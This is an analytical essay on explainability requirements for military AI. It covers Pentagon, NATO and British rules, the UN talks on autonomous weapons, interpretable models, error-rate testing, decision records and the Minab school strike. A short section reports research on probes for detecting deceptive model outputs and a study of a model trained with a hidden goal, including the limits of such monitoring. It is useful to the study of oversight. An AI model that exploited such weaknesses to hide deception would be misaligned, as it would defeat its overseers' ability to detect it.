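Additional Protocol I contains no duty to explain a model's output, but since 2020 defence ministries and alliances have written their own rules for military AI. Most require somebody to understand the system, though an army could satisfy nearly all of them without telling an analyst why the system selected a particular target.

### American, NATO and British rules

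The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, one of which is "traceable". Its Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems dates from 2012, and a revised version took effect in January 2023. NATO's first AI strategy, from October 2021, includes "explainability and traceability" among its six principles of responsible use, and the allies revised the strategy in July 2024. Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, its internal directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it.

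| Text | Requirement | Force | Who has to understand | What staff must test or audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ethical principles (2020) | "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods" | Pentagon policy | "relevant personnel" | Methods, data sources and documentation; the system's safety and effectiveness |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Technologies and data sources "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel" | Binding inside the Pentagon | Relevant personnel; trained operators, for the interface | The weapon's performance in realistic conditions |
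| NATO strategy (2021) | AI applications "appropriately understandable and transparent" | Political commitment by the allies | Not specified | The AI application |
| NATO revision (2024) | Reaffirms the 2021 principles | Political commitment by the allies | Not specified | AI systems, through shared testing facilities |
| JSP 936 (2024) | Systems and outputs "appropriately understood by relevant individuals" | Mandatory inside the British ministry | Relevant individuals, depending on their role | Systems or their outputs |
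| Political Declaration (2023) | "Transparent" and "auditable" methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation | Not legally binding | Each state's own defence staff | The same documents; the system's safety and effectiveness |

Four of the six rows, or the principles they reaffirm, use the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", and the ministry that buys the software decides what it means. British policy explains this in the most detail. Under it, the understanding a person needs depends on their role and may include a system's purpose, its limitations, how it can fail and when nobody should use it. A good training course could cover all of this. It would teach an analyst that the software does badly with phones that change hands, but not that this man's rating depended on such a phone.

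Several of the rules concern how developers built a model, not what it did in a given case. Scott Sullivan criticises the Political Declaration for this in a Lieber Institute article, arguing that it addresses only the parts of a model. Audits of those parts can still be valuable. An auditor might have found the civil defence workers reportedly counted as Hamas operatives in Lavender's training data, but not which of the people marked later got their rating because of that mistake.

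The British policy behind JSP 936 accepts audits as a substitute for explanations. It states that some machine-learning systems are difficult to explain fully, and requires the ministry to be able to audit either the systems or their outputs to the satisfaction of the people responsible for them. An audit of outputs might check a thousand labels against the correct ones and count the errors. This would help a commander decide whether to rely on the software at all, but it wouldn't explain why the software assigned any particular label.

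Directive 3000.09 is the only text in the table that both applies the word "explainable" to a weapon's technology and binds the staff who build and buy it. The directive covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage targets that an operator has selected. Its requirement probably does not extend to Maven, because Maven is software for intelligence and command, although the strikes it helps to plan are just as lethal.

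None of the six texts requires proof that an explanation is faithful. The tests they call for measure whether a system works, but a system can label vehicles correctly while its explanation tool identifies the wrong features. A supplier could sell a target classifier as explainable even if its heat-map tool had failed the randomisation test, and nothing in the table would clearly rule this out. The allies could apply the "verification, assessment and validation mechanisms" in NATO's 2021 principle to explanations as well as labels, but the principle does not require them to.

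### Nobody owes the target an explanation

These rules give a right to understand the system only to people who work for the armed forces that use it or for their government. People on a target list have no such right, and neither do relatives of someone killed by mistake. A court would have to obtain the reasons for a target's selection through its own procedures.

In civilian law, by contrast, the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk AI systems contribute to a decision that seriously affects them. The organisation that used the system must describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For example, a person could use this right if a bank refused them a loan after an AI system assessed their creditworthiness.

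The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs them. The exclusion depends on how a system is used, so the Act would apply to a police force that bought the software an army had used to rate people by their phone records. Someone arrested because of such a rating could therefore have a right to an explanation that the Act would not give to the target of an air strike based on the same rating. There are practical reasons for this difference, since an army can hardly explain an attack to an enemy fighter beforehand. Those reasons are weaker once the attack is over, and they do not apply to explanations given to a confidential investigation.

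### Have states retreated from explainability?

Sullivan argued in August 2024 that most recent texts had moved away from explainability as a principle. He cited NATO's revised strategy, which recommits the allies to the principles of 2021 but sets no goal for making AI explainable, and the Political Declaration, which does not mention explainability or interpretability. He suggested that the success of generative AI had encouraged states to develop systems first and address explainability later. Many people also believe that more accurate models are harder to explain, which would make explainability seem to require giving up some accuracy.

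His observations about the two documents are accurate, but they are weak evidence of a retreat. The Political Declaration's sentence on transparent and auditable methods closely follows the Pentagon's 2020 "traceable" principle, which did not contain the word "explainable" either. The United States was offering other countries its existing policy. The wording was weaker than what NATO members had agreed in 2021, but those that endorsed the Declaration did not withdraw from the earlier commitment, which the 2024 revision confirmed.

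The American weapons directive, by contrast, added a requirement for explainable technologies and data sources in 2023, the same year as the Declaration. The 2012 version required interfaces that trained operators could readily understand. Sullivan's article does not discuss the new requirement.

Two further texts appeared within three months of his article. In September 2024, some 60 states endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" at a summit on military AI in Seoul. Under this non-binding document, personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace the outputs of military AI, and work on explainability should continue. JSP 936 followed in November. The directive turned the underlying principle, which the British ministry had published in 2022, into instructions that staff have to follow.

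Events in 2026 fit Sullivan's account better. In January, Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon that gave priority to speed, on the grounds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Its passage on responsible AI deals with ideological bias in models and suppliers' restrictions on lawful military use, not with whether operators understand the output. The strategy also called for AI agents to assist with everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. It did not repeal the ethical principles or Directive 3000.09, but it gives a programme manager choosing between early delivery and another round of tests on an explanation tool a clear indication that his superiors prefer early delivery.

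The claim of a general retreat is too strong for the period Sullivan was writing about. Binding national rules became somewhat more specific between 2023 and 2024, although the broadest international declaration left explainability out. In September 2026, diplomats at the United Nations removed the word from a draft after it had disappeared once before and come back.

### A clause in the United Nations talks

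The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and incendiaries. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked on "a set of elements of an instrument", a phrase chosen so that the parties did not have to agree in advance on whether the instrument would be a treaty.

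The talks do not cover decision-support systems. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft dated 18 December, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Gospel, Lavender and Maven recommend targets to people, so even the draft's strictest explainability clause would not have applied to them.

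An earlier version of the draft, quoted by Human Rights Watch, did call on states to ensure that the effects of these weapons are "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". The clause was in a list of measures for keeping weapons under human judgement and control.

The December 2025 text no longer contained the clause, though parts of the idea survived elsewhere in it. Under this text, states should ensure that the people responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, use tests and training to make sure that people understand its capabilities and limitations, and provide "understandable human-machine interfaces". The ability to anticipate effects is much the same as predictability, but nothing in the text clearly replaced traceability, so a weapon could meet all of these requirements without storing any information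 about why it attacked.

Human Rights Watch asked the experts to put the paragraph back, arguing that human control is not meaningful without those four characteristics. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, defended the remaining measures, calling users' "functional understanding" a key component of meaningful human control.

The requirement appeared again in the draft report that the Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated on 7 July 2026. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), paragraph 39(c) of that draft required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability "with respect to the operation and functioning" of the weapons. The ICRC read it together with paragraph 32, which prohibited using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires.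 In the ICRC's view, the two paragraphs put the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

The July draft restored the four words, but it required the weapon's functioning to be explainable, whereas the earlier version had required this of the weapon's effects.

### Explaining effects and explaining functioning

An explanation of a weapon can cover its effects, meaning what it will attack, in which circumstances and with what damage, or its functioning, meaning how it gets from sensor data to an attack. A person who understands the effects may not understand the functioning, and vice versa.

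How a landmine works is easy to explain. When someone steps on a plate, the pressure sets off the charge. The mine's effects are much harder to predict, because nobody knows who will step on it or when. By contrast, the engineers of an anti-ship missile guided by a neural network may be unable to explain how the network recognises a warship, but a commander who fires the missile into a stretch of sea containing only warships can predict its effects well.

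Suppose an autonomous weapon has the same fault as the model that mistook a lorry for a rocket launcher because of the earth wall around it. Suppose also that in 200 simulated missions over farmland, the weapon attacks a civilian lorry behind an embankment 150 times. These results describe an effect, and a commander who saw them would keep the weapon away from farmland without needing to know that the earth walls caused the attacks.

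An explanation of how the weapon functions would tell him more, provided it is faithful. If he learned that the weapon responds to earth walls, he could also expect it to attack lorries in gravel pits and behind flood defences, where nobody had tested it. If the explanation tool had wrongly named the "long tubes" on the lorry as the trigger, he would conclude that an ordinary lorry in a gravel pit was safe. Engineers could expose the error by simulating an ordinary lorry in a gravel pit. One way to check an explanation of how a weapon functions is therefore to test the effects it predicts.

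Tests show a weapon's effects only under the conditions they cover, which is why delegates in Geneva spent so long on a neighbouring clause about simulations. The ICRC supported testing in "realistic and variable" environments. A later version omitted "variable", and a delegation from Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security objected that states could then test a weapon in a narrow range of settings that did not resemble its actual use. Australia and Mexico wanted "realistic" restored as well. Without varied tests, a state might meet a requirement to know a weapon's effects by knowing them only on one test range.

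Commanders and investigators also need different kinds of explanation. A commander has to judge the expected effects before activating the weapon. An investigator already knows that the lorry burned and needs to know how the weapon functioned, in order to learn why it selected the lorry. A rule that covers only expected effects would therefore help the commander but give the investigator little.

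### The final week in Geneva

The experts began debating the clause, now numbered 40(c), on 2 September. The source is the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of unofficial, machine-made transcripts, so individual words may be wrong. In den Bosch had revised the clause in August, removing the qualifier "adequate" because it was ambiguous and adding that the weapon's effects, as well as its operation, should be predictable. He acknowledged that the terminology was a problem for some delegations, while others considered it "a crucial condition for the lawful use" of such weapons.

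Pakistan made the fullest case for keeping all four terms. It argued that people need predictability to anticipate what a weapon will do, and so to judge whether an attack will be lawful. Their judgement is worth little unless the weapon is also reliable, meaning that it consistently behaves as they anticipated. Afterwards, states have to investigate possible violations and hold individuals accountable, which Pakistan argued they cannot do without traceability and explainability. On this view, dropping any one of the terms would leave states without the means to carry out another part of the text.

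The United States objected to the paragraph's starting point, saying that the law of armed conflict contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon system. It proposed to connect understanding with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Its version would have had states test the weapon's reliability, including how it identifies, selects and engages targets, but left out traceability and explainability. The American point is correct as a statement of existing law, but the experts' task was to propose elements of a new instrument, so the lack of an existing rule was not in itself a reason to leave one out.

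Russia said it still did not understand what the concepts meant or how anyone would apply them, and offered to work on definitions. The United Arab Emirates noted that explainability, traceability and predictability had no agreed technical or legal definition. Türkiye worried about the standard, since nobody can guarantee absolute predictability for a system that learns. Australia, Singapore and Japan were willing to keep the clause but wanted to add a word such as "adequately" or "sufficiently".

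The complaint about definitions had some basis, because even supporters of the clause used the terms differently. Pakistan and the Chair connected traceability with finding the person responsible. Britain said in a later session that day, according to the United Nations transcript, that this was not the term's usual meaning. Specialists generally use it to mean being able to reconstruct an AI system's life cycle, the history of its data and the "decision logic" behind its outputs. Britain considered this so close to explainability that it suggested keeping only "explainable".

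To get around the dispute, the joint delegation from Utrecht and the Asia Pacific Institute proposed replacing the labels with concrete duties in other paragraphs, and showed that the draft already contained most of them. The ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate covered predictability, the provisions on testing and biased data covered reliability, and the requirements that people understand the weapon covered explainability. Only traceability was largely missing, so the delegation suggested adding a sentence that would require states to keep records, such as operational logs, to review how a weapon had functioned.

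This proposal would have been easier to enforce than the original clause, because an inspector can check whether a log exists. It would also have weakened explainability, because a person can understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations without knowing the reason for a particular attack. The log would contain that reason only if engineers had designed the weapon to record it.

The Chair circulated a new draft the next morning. The clause, again numbered 39(c), no longer included "explainable" but kept "reliable", "predictable" and "traceable", nearly the reverse of what Britain had suggested. According to the United Nations transcript of that session, he said he had tried to clarify what the concepts meant and required. He also changed the opening of paragraph 39 so that states no longer had to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities and limitations, only that these "can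 be understood", because understanding itself is difficult to ensure.

That afternoon, Chile and Stop Killer Robots criticised the removal of explainability, and Pakistan, Austria and Peru said they regretted it. A speaker from Nottingham University proposed restoring the term and defining it as "understanding inputs, outputs, behavior, and performance" of the weapons "under foreseeable conditions of use". This definition would have answered Russia's complaint, but a state could have met it without any explanation of how a weapon works, because a person can understand a weapon's inputs and outputs by watching it in tests.

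The United States still preferred to delete what remained of the clause. The United Nations transcript of the afternoon session shows that Israel supported the deletion and was particularly concerned about the word "traceable". It said it was unclear what standards the terms set or how they related to the law of armed conflict. Switzerland asked how a state could comply with that law, for instance when estimating collateral damage, if it could not predict a weapon's effects. Ireland, Panama and Belgium also wanted to keep the clause. Pakistan repeated that there could be no accountability without traceability, but was open to any qualifier. The Chair postponed the matter with a day left.

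### What the experts adopted

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The following week, in den Bosch presented it to the committee preparing the Review Conference, where all CCW parties would decide what to do with it. In *United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the committee meeting, he describes a range of measures to reduce risk. All of them depend on a requirement that "the use and anticipated effects" of the weapons in different circumstances "can be understood".

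His summary matches the opening of the old paragraph 39, but it does not mention explainability or show whether "reliable", "predictable" and "traceable" were still in the text after the last night of negotiations. The authoritative wording is in the final report, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The paragraph numbers had changed again by the evening of adoption. In a statement recorded by the United Nations, Türkiye referred to the paragraph on legal reviews as 37, but it had been 38 the day before. If the clause was kept, it is therefore probably 38(c) in the final report.

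The word "explainable" probably did not return to the draft. Several states that regretted its removal had already said they could accept the draft without it, and Peru wanted to restore it only if others reopened the rest of the clause.

According to the Chair's summary, the agreed requirement concerns the weapon's effects, as the clause did before December 2025. But it is weaker than the earlier version, which required the effects to be explainable to the people responsible for using the weapon. The summary does not specify who must be able to understand them. A government might therefore argue that it had met the requirement even if the manufacturer's engineers could understand the effects but the commander who activated the weapon could not.

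The requirement also does not specify that an explanation must be true. This matters less for explanations of a weapon's effects than for explanations of how it functions, because testers can compare a predicted effect with what the weapon does. If an investigator wants to know why a weapon attacked a particular lorry, the requirement does not protect against a convincing but false reason.

### The Review Conference and the dispute over a treaty

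The experts, who could only make recommendations, used their report to ask the Review Conference to endorse the elements and to decide by consensus on future work. This left open whether the next step would be treaty negotiations.

Support for negotiations had been growing. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports that 42 states declared in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By August 2026, the number had passed 70, including 66 parties to the CCW, according to Stop Killer Robots. That was just over half of the parties, which is not enough because the CCW works by consensus.

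Austria argued most directly for a binding protocol. It told the preparatory committee that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the remaining disagreements, and that negotiations should be based on the agreed elements. But it was disappointed with those elements, and complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. The ICRC also wanted negotiations to begin in 2027. It considered the elements a sufficient starting point, but wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule that other autonomous weapons may target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

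Russia and the United States, among others, opposed a new binding instrument because they considered existing law sufficient. Russia told the committee that it saw no convincing arguments for further restrictions, and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. It wanted the experts' group to continue as a forum for discussion. Türkiye joined the consensus on the report, on the understanding that the elements created no new obligations, and said the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

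Other states took positions in between. China supported developing rules within the CCW and wanted a new mandate that everyone could accept, but did not commit to a treaty at that meeting. Britain also wanted a mandate that built on the report and had broad support.

The conference met for five days in November 2026 and agreed on a compromise. According to the Turkish news outlet Anews, a group of governmental experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty.

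The ICRC also pointed to a resolution from the previous month, in which 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations on an instrument. That is more than twice as many as had said they were ready to negotiate on the CCW draft. But a state can vote for negotiations on "an instrument" and still prefer a non-binding one, so the 163 cannot all be counted as supporters of a treaty.

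Under the new mandate, governments that want explainability can try to reintroduce it. In September, Ireland had accepted the removal of another paragraph, on making and transferring unlawful weapons. It did so on the understanding that the list of elements was not exhaustive and that states could add to it later, and it said the same applied to many other concepts.

Even a binding protocol would not automatically make the clause an obligation. Paragraph 39 of the 3 September draft was a recommendation because it used "should", whereas the paragraph on legal reviews used "must". If the experts copied the wording of paragraph 39 into a binding treaty, the treaty would still only encourage governments to make their weapons predictable and traceable.

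## Interpretable models, testing and decision records as alternatives

In Geneva, one delegation proposed replacing the word "explainable" with duties that an inspector could check, such as testing a weapon and keeping its operational logs. Tests and logs are two alternatives to post-hoc explanations. An army can also build models that people can read directly, or have engineers examine the internal calculations of opaque models.

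### Models that people can read

The formula for the invented vehicle is an inherently interpretable model, which means its computation is the explanation. Anyone who knows the formula and the threshold can see that heat never changes whether a vehicle goes on the list, although Shapley values ranked heat first.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argued that an explanation that matched a complicated model in every case would be equivalent to that model and would make the original unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it matches the model 90 per cent of the time, a reader cannot tell whether a given case is among the other 10 per cent.

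This objection works well against simple stand-ins for a whole model, but it is weaker against explanations of a single case. For example, "The vehicle would not be on the list if it were outside the convoy" is exactly right for that vehicle, even though it leaves out most of the formula.

Rudin also disputed the common belief that readable models are less accurate. When the data are a table of meaningful facts, many models tend to be about equally accurate, and she argued that such a large group probably includes a simple one. One of her examples was COMPAS, a commercial program that rates how likely American defendants are to reoffend and can use more than 130 facts about each defendant. She and her colleagues found three rules that were about as accurate. They predict a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for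 anyone with more than three earlier offences.

A readable model can also expose a fault that nobody was looking for. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described hospital data in which asthma seemed to lower the risk of dying from pneumonia, because hospitals had been sending asthma patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. In a readable model, doctors could see the term for asthma and remove it. If Lavender had been readable, an engineer might have noticed that it gave points for working in civil defence.

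Rudin's argument applies more directly to rating people from tabular data than to analyzing drone images. But Lavender's data are secret, so outsiders cannot check whether a simple model would have done as well.

Seeing how a model works does not necessarily help people catch its mistakes. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had several thousand people estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting its outputs than people who saw only the outputs, but worse at noticing its large errors. The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted the people who saw it.

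### Readable steps for images

A single pixel means nothing to a person, so a formula with 50,000 pixels in it would be unreadable however simple its arithmetic. In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues tested a design with a readable intermediate step. A network first estimates concepts that people have named, and a simple second model bases its answer on those estimates alone. For the lorry, the network might give 0.9 for "tubes on the flatbed" and 0.1 for "radar mast". An analyst who recognises the tubes as irrigation pipes can set the first number to zero and see whether the label changes, which a heat map does not allow.

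The loss of accuracy depended on the task. When grading knee X-rays, the concept models did about as well as an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, the ordinary network got 17.5 per cent wrong, the best concept model about 20 per cent, and versions with separately trained parts about 24 per cent. When the researchers put the birds in front of unfamiliar backgrounds, the ordinary network got more than 60 per cent wrong and the concept models about half. An army that compared the models only on familiar backgrounds would have chosen the ordinary network, which did worse on unfamiliar ones.

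Another design compares parts of a picture with stored examples and gives explanations such as "this wing looks like that wing". Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues found in 2019 that it lost at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy on bird photographs. But Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that image compression, which people barely notice, could greatly change the network's similarity score for two parts. The network can therefore match two parts for reasons other than the resemblance an analyst sees.

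In both designs, an ordinary, unreadable network still turns pixels into concepts or similarities. It might give "tubes" a score of 0.9 because it has detected the earth wall. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues also found in 2021 that concept estimates can carry hidden information. For example, the difference between 0.90 and 0.87 may encode something about the background, which the second model can learn to use. People also have to label every concept in thousands of training images.

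### Reading a model's internal states

Nobody has built a readable language model that can summarise intelligence as well as Claude. Researchers instead examine a model's activations, the numbers it calculates between input and output. Their simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on those numbers:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are values learned in training, and σ turns the total into a probability. For the warehouse, engineers could collect activations from cases where an earlier comment changed the model's answer and cases where it didn't, then train a probe to tell them apart. The probe might detect the comment's influence even if the model's chain of thought didn't mention it.

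Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tried something similar in 2025, with a probe for deception in Llama-3.3-70B. They set the threshold so that the probe raised a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, and it then detected 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses. They still considered it too weak to be a robust defence. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, such a probe would raise about one true alarm for every ten false ones.

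Probes can also fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that existing designs performed poorly when inputs changed from short to long. They had to develop new designs for long texts, and target files are usually long.

A more ambitious method follows a model's calculation step by step. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a substitute made of 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and traced which features affected which. They then suppressed some of those features in the original model to check that its output changed as expected. The work showed how the model actually added 36 and 59.

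The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tested, and the stand-in model predicted the same next token as the original model about half the time. Understanding how the model processed a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours, so an analyst with nine reports and ten minutes could not use the method, although an investigator with months might.

Engineers also need access to the model. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then gave the model to four teams. The three teams that could examine its internals and training data found the goal, and the fourth, which could examine neither, did not. Because the successful teams used the training data as well as the activations, the result does not show how much reading internal states helped on its own. It does suggest that an army that can reach a commercial model only through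 the supplier's interface has a poor chance of finding a hidden fault.

### What a known error rate can justify

Suppose independent tests find that software mislabels 2 per cent of vehicles, while analysts mislabel 6 per cent of the same ones. A commander who rejects the software because its labels come without an explanation would accept three times as many mistakes. The philosopher Alex John London made a similar argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience and trials had shown that it was effective.

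The error rate can justify relying on the software only to the extent that the tests can pin it down. If software makes an error with probability p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest error rate still compatible with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A system that makes no errors in 300 trials could still have a true error rate of about 1 per cent. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). In a campaign of that size, even a small error rate could mean many mistakes.

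| Independent trials, no errors | Highest error rate not ruled out | Errors in 13,000 targets at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | about 1,235 |
| 300 | 1% | about 130 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 13 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The last column only shows how little assurance a test of ordinary size provides, even when it finds no errors. It is not an estimate of American errors in Iran.

The trials also have to be independent. If the 300 images show 30 vehicles ten times each, the software may get all ten pictures of a vehicle right for the same reason. In the worst case, the test provides only as much evidence as 30 independent trials.

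An error rate measured in one place can also be badly wrong for another, even if the software behaves identically in both. Suppose a detector correctly flags 99 per cent of rocket launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilian lorries. On a test range with 500 of each, it flags 495 launchers and 5 lorries, so 1 per cent of its nominations are wrong. In a farming district with 10 launchers and 5,000 lorries, it flags about 10 launchers and 50 lorries, so five out of six nominations are wrong.

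In practice, the software's behaviour also changes. Shaya's radar networks did much worse on new ground. Data about people can shift even faster. For example, once bombing has driven most of a population from its homes, a rating that counts frequent changes of address no longer separates fighters from anyone else, and an error rate measured before the war no longer applies.

An enemy changes the conditions on purpose. An enemy who learns that a detector looks for long tubes can cover the tubes on his launchers and put pipes on decoys. Testers cannot test for a trick that nobody has thought of yet. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, warns that trained systems behave unpredictably outside their training conditions. It contrasts air defence, where autonomous targeting has worked within narrow limits, with proposals to extend autonomous targeting to ground combat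 and cities.

An essay in War on the Rocks argues that the Pentagon cannot independently verify what its AI suppliers deliver, even though a recent memorandum orders standardised testing methods. If so, commanders depend on error rates reported by the companies that sell the software.

### Records that let investigators repeat a decision

A decision record contains the inputs, model version, outputs, screen contents and human actions behind one engagement decision. It should let an investigator run the recommendation again. Traceability rules, by contrast, mostly concern how developers built a system.

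| What to store | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Images, reports and database entries as they were at the time, with their sources and dates | Whether an input was false, old or missing |
| Every model's exact version, settings and thresholds | Whether the same inputs still produce the same recommendation |
| The output of each step, from detection to ranking | Where an error entered |
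| For a language model, the full prompt, the retrieved passages and the sampling settings | What the model had in front of it |
| The screen as the user saw it, including any explanation | What the person could have known |
| Each action by a person, with its time | Who opened which evidence, and for how long |

With all of this, the investigator can ask questions other than the one the explanation tool's designers chose. Besides recalculating a man's rating without one phone's data, she can move the threshold, replace an old image with a newer one, or try a different translation of a text message. If the explanation on the screen named three visits to a military base, she can delete those visits and find out whether they mattered.

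Language models make this harder because they rarely produce the same text twice. In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off, and still got 80 different answers. The answers varied because a server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order of the arithmetic. This changes tiny rounding errors, which can eventually change a word. When the researchers altered the software, all 1,000 answers were identical, but it ran more slowly.

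Without such software, the investigator has to run the model many times with and without an input, such as the comment about the warehouse. She can learn from this how often the comment changes the answer, but not whether it did so on the night of the strike.

If the supplier has replaced the model since the strike, a rerun tests the replacement. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but preserving them does not give investigators access. Investigators also have to restore the search program that picks reports for the prompt to its earlier state, or it will retrieve reports that arrived after the strike.

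Good records are expensive to store and dangerous if an adversary obtains them, since a complete file reveals sources, methods and thresholds. Reviewing them after a strike is also too late to protect the people it hit. They can help prevent later deaths only if somebody reads them and corrects the fault.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in the Los Angeles Times, reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. UN and Iranian officials counted at least 168 deaths, according to Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026).

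The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Livingstone, citing Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, reports that the school was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

People briefed on the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry said it had found that Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information, according to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), which cites the New York Times. More than 120 House Democrats asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it (Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*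 (2026) reproduces the questions).

A week later, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported an answer from former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They believed that the compound had probably been on a list analysts compiled over decades, and that the analysts had missed the changes in the images or failed to enter them in the targeting database. Albergotti thinks AI would be unlikely to make this error. An internet search could have found the school, and software that compares old and new images could have found the wall. His sources did not know whether anyone had asked for such a comparison.

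In September, officials involved in the full investigation gave Bloomberg a less reassuring account of AI's role. They confirmed that the intelligence was out of date. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The site therefore entered Maven still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility and came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Staff used to spend hours preparing target lists, but much of that work now took minutes.

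The officials also said that some personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Nobody has established why they expected this. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault.

The two accounts agree on where the false information came from but conflict on whether AI contributed to the strike. The September account deserves more weight on AI's role because its sources had worked on the investigation. People made the original mistake and failed to correct it, but their trust in the software may have given them less reason to check again. The September account still relies on anonymous officials who could share only part of what they knew.

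What Maven's screen actually showed is not public. Even a perfectly faithful explanation, such as "recommended because the database lists this site as a Revolutionary Guard naval facility", would not have revealed that the building was a school. It would have accurately described how the software used the database entry, but the entry itself was wrong. Such an explanation would have helped only if it had led someone to check the classification, and adding the date of the last check would have given them a better reason to do so.

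A readable model would have had the same limitation. It might have correctly applied an easily understood rule, such as "naval facilities of the Revolutionary Guard rank first". Engineers looking at a network's internal states might have found that it represented the site as military, because the database listed it that way. Tests could have exposed the weakness only if they had included database entries known to be out of date. Tests with clean data would have shown a very low error rate without revealing the problem.

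A decision record could answer more of the open questions. It would show whether the screen displayed the age of the intelligence, whether anyone opened a recent image, and whether something in the interface suggested that Maven had checked the data. Investigators could remove the old classification, run the ranking again and see whether the school stayed on the list. They could also add the analyst's 2019 note, but a record limited to Maven would not have contained it, because Maven never received it.

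After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. It is not known how many they miss, and staff who overestimated the old version could easily do the same with this one.

The Pentagon opened its formal investigation in March under a general from outside Central Command, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a later CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence. Officials told Bloomberg that by late September the main report had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon had not released it.

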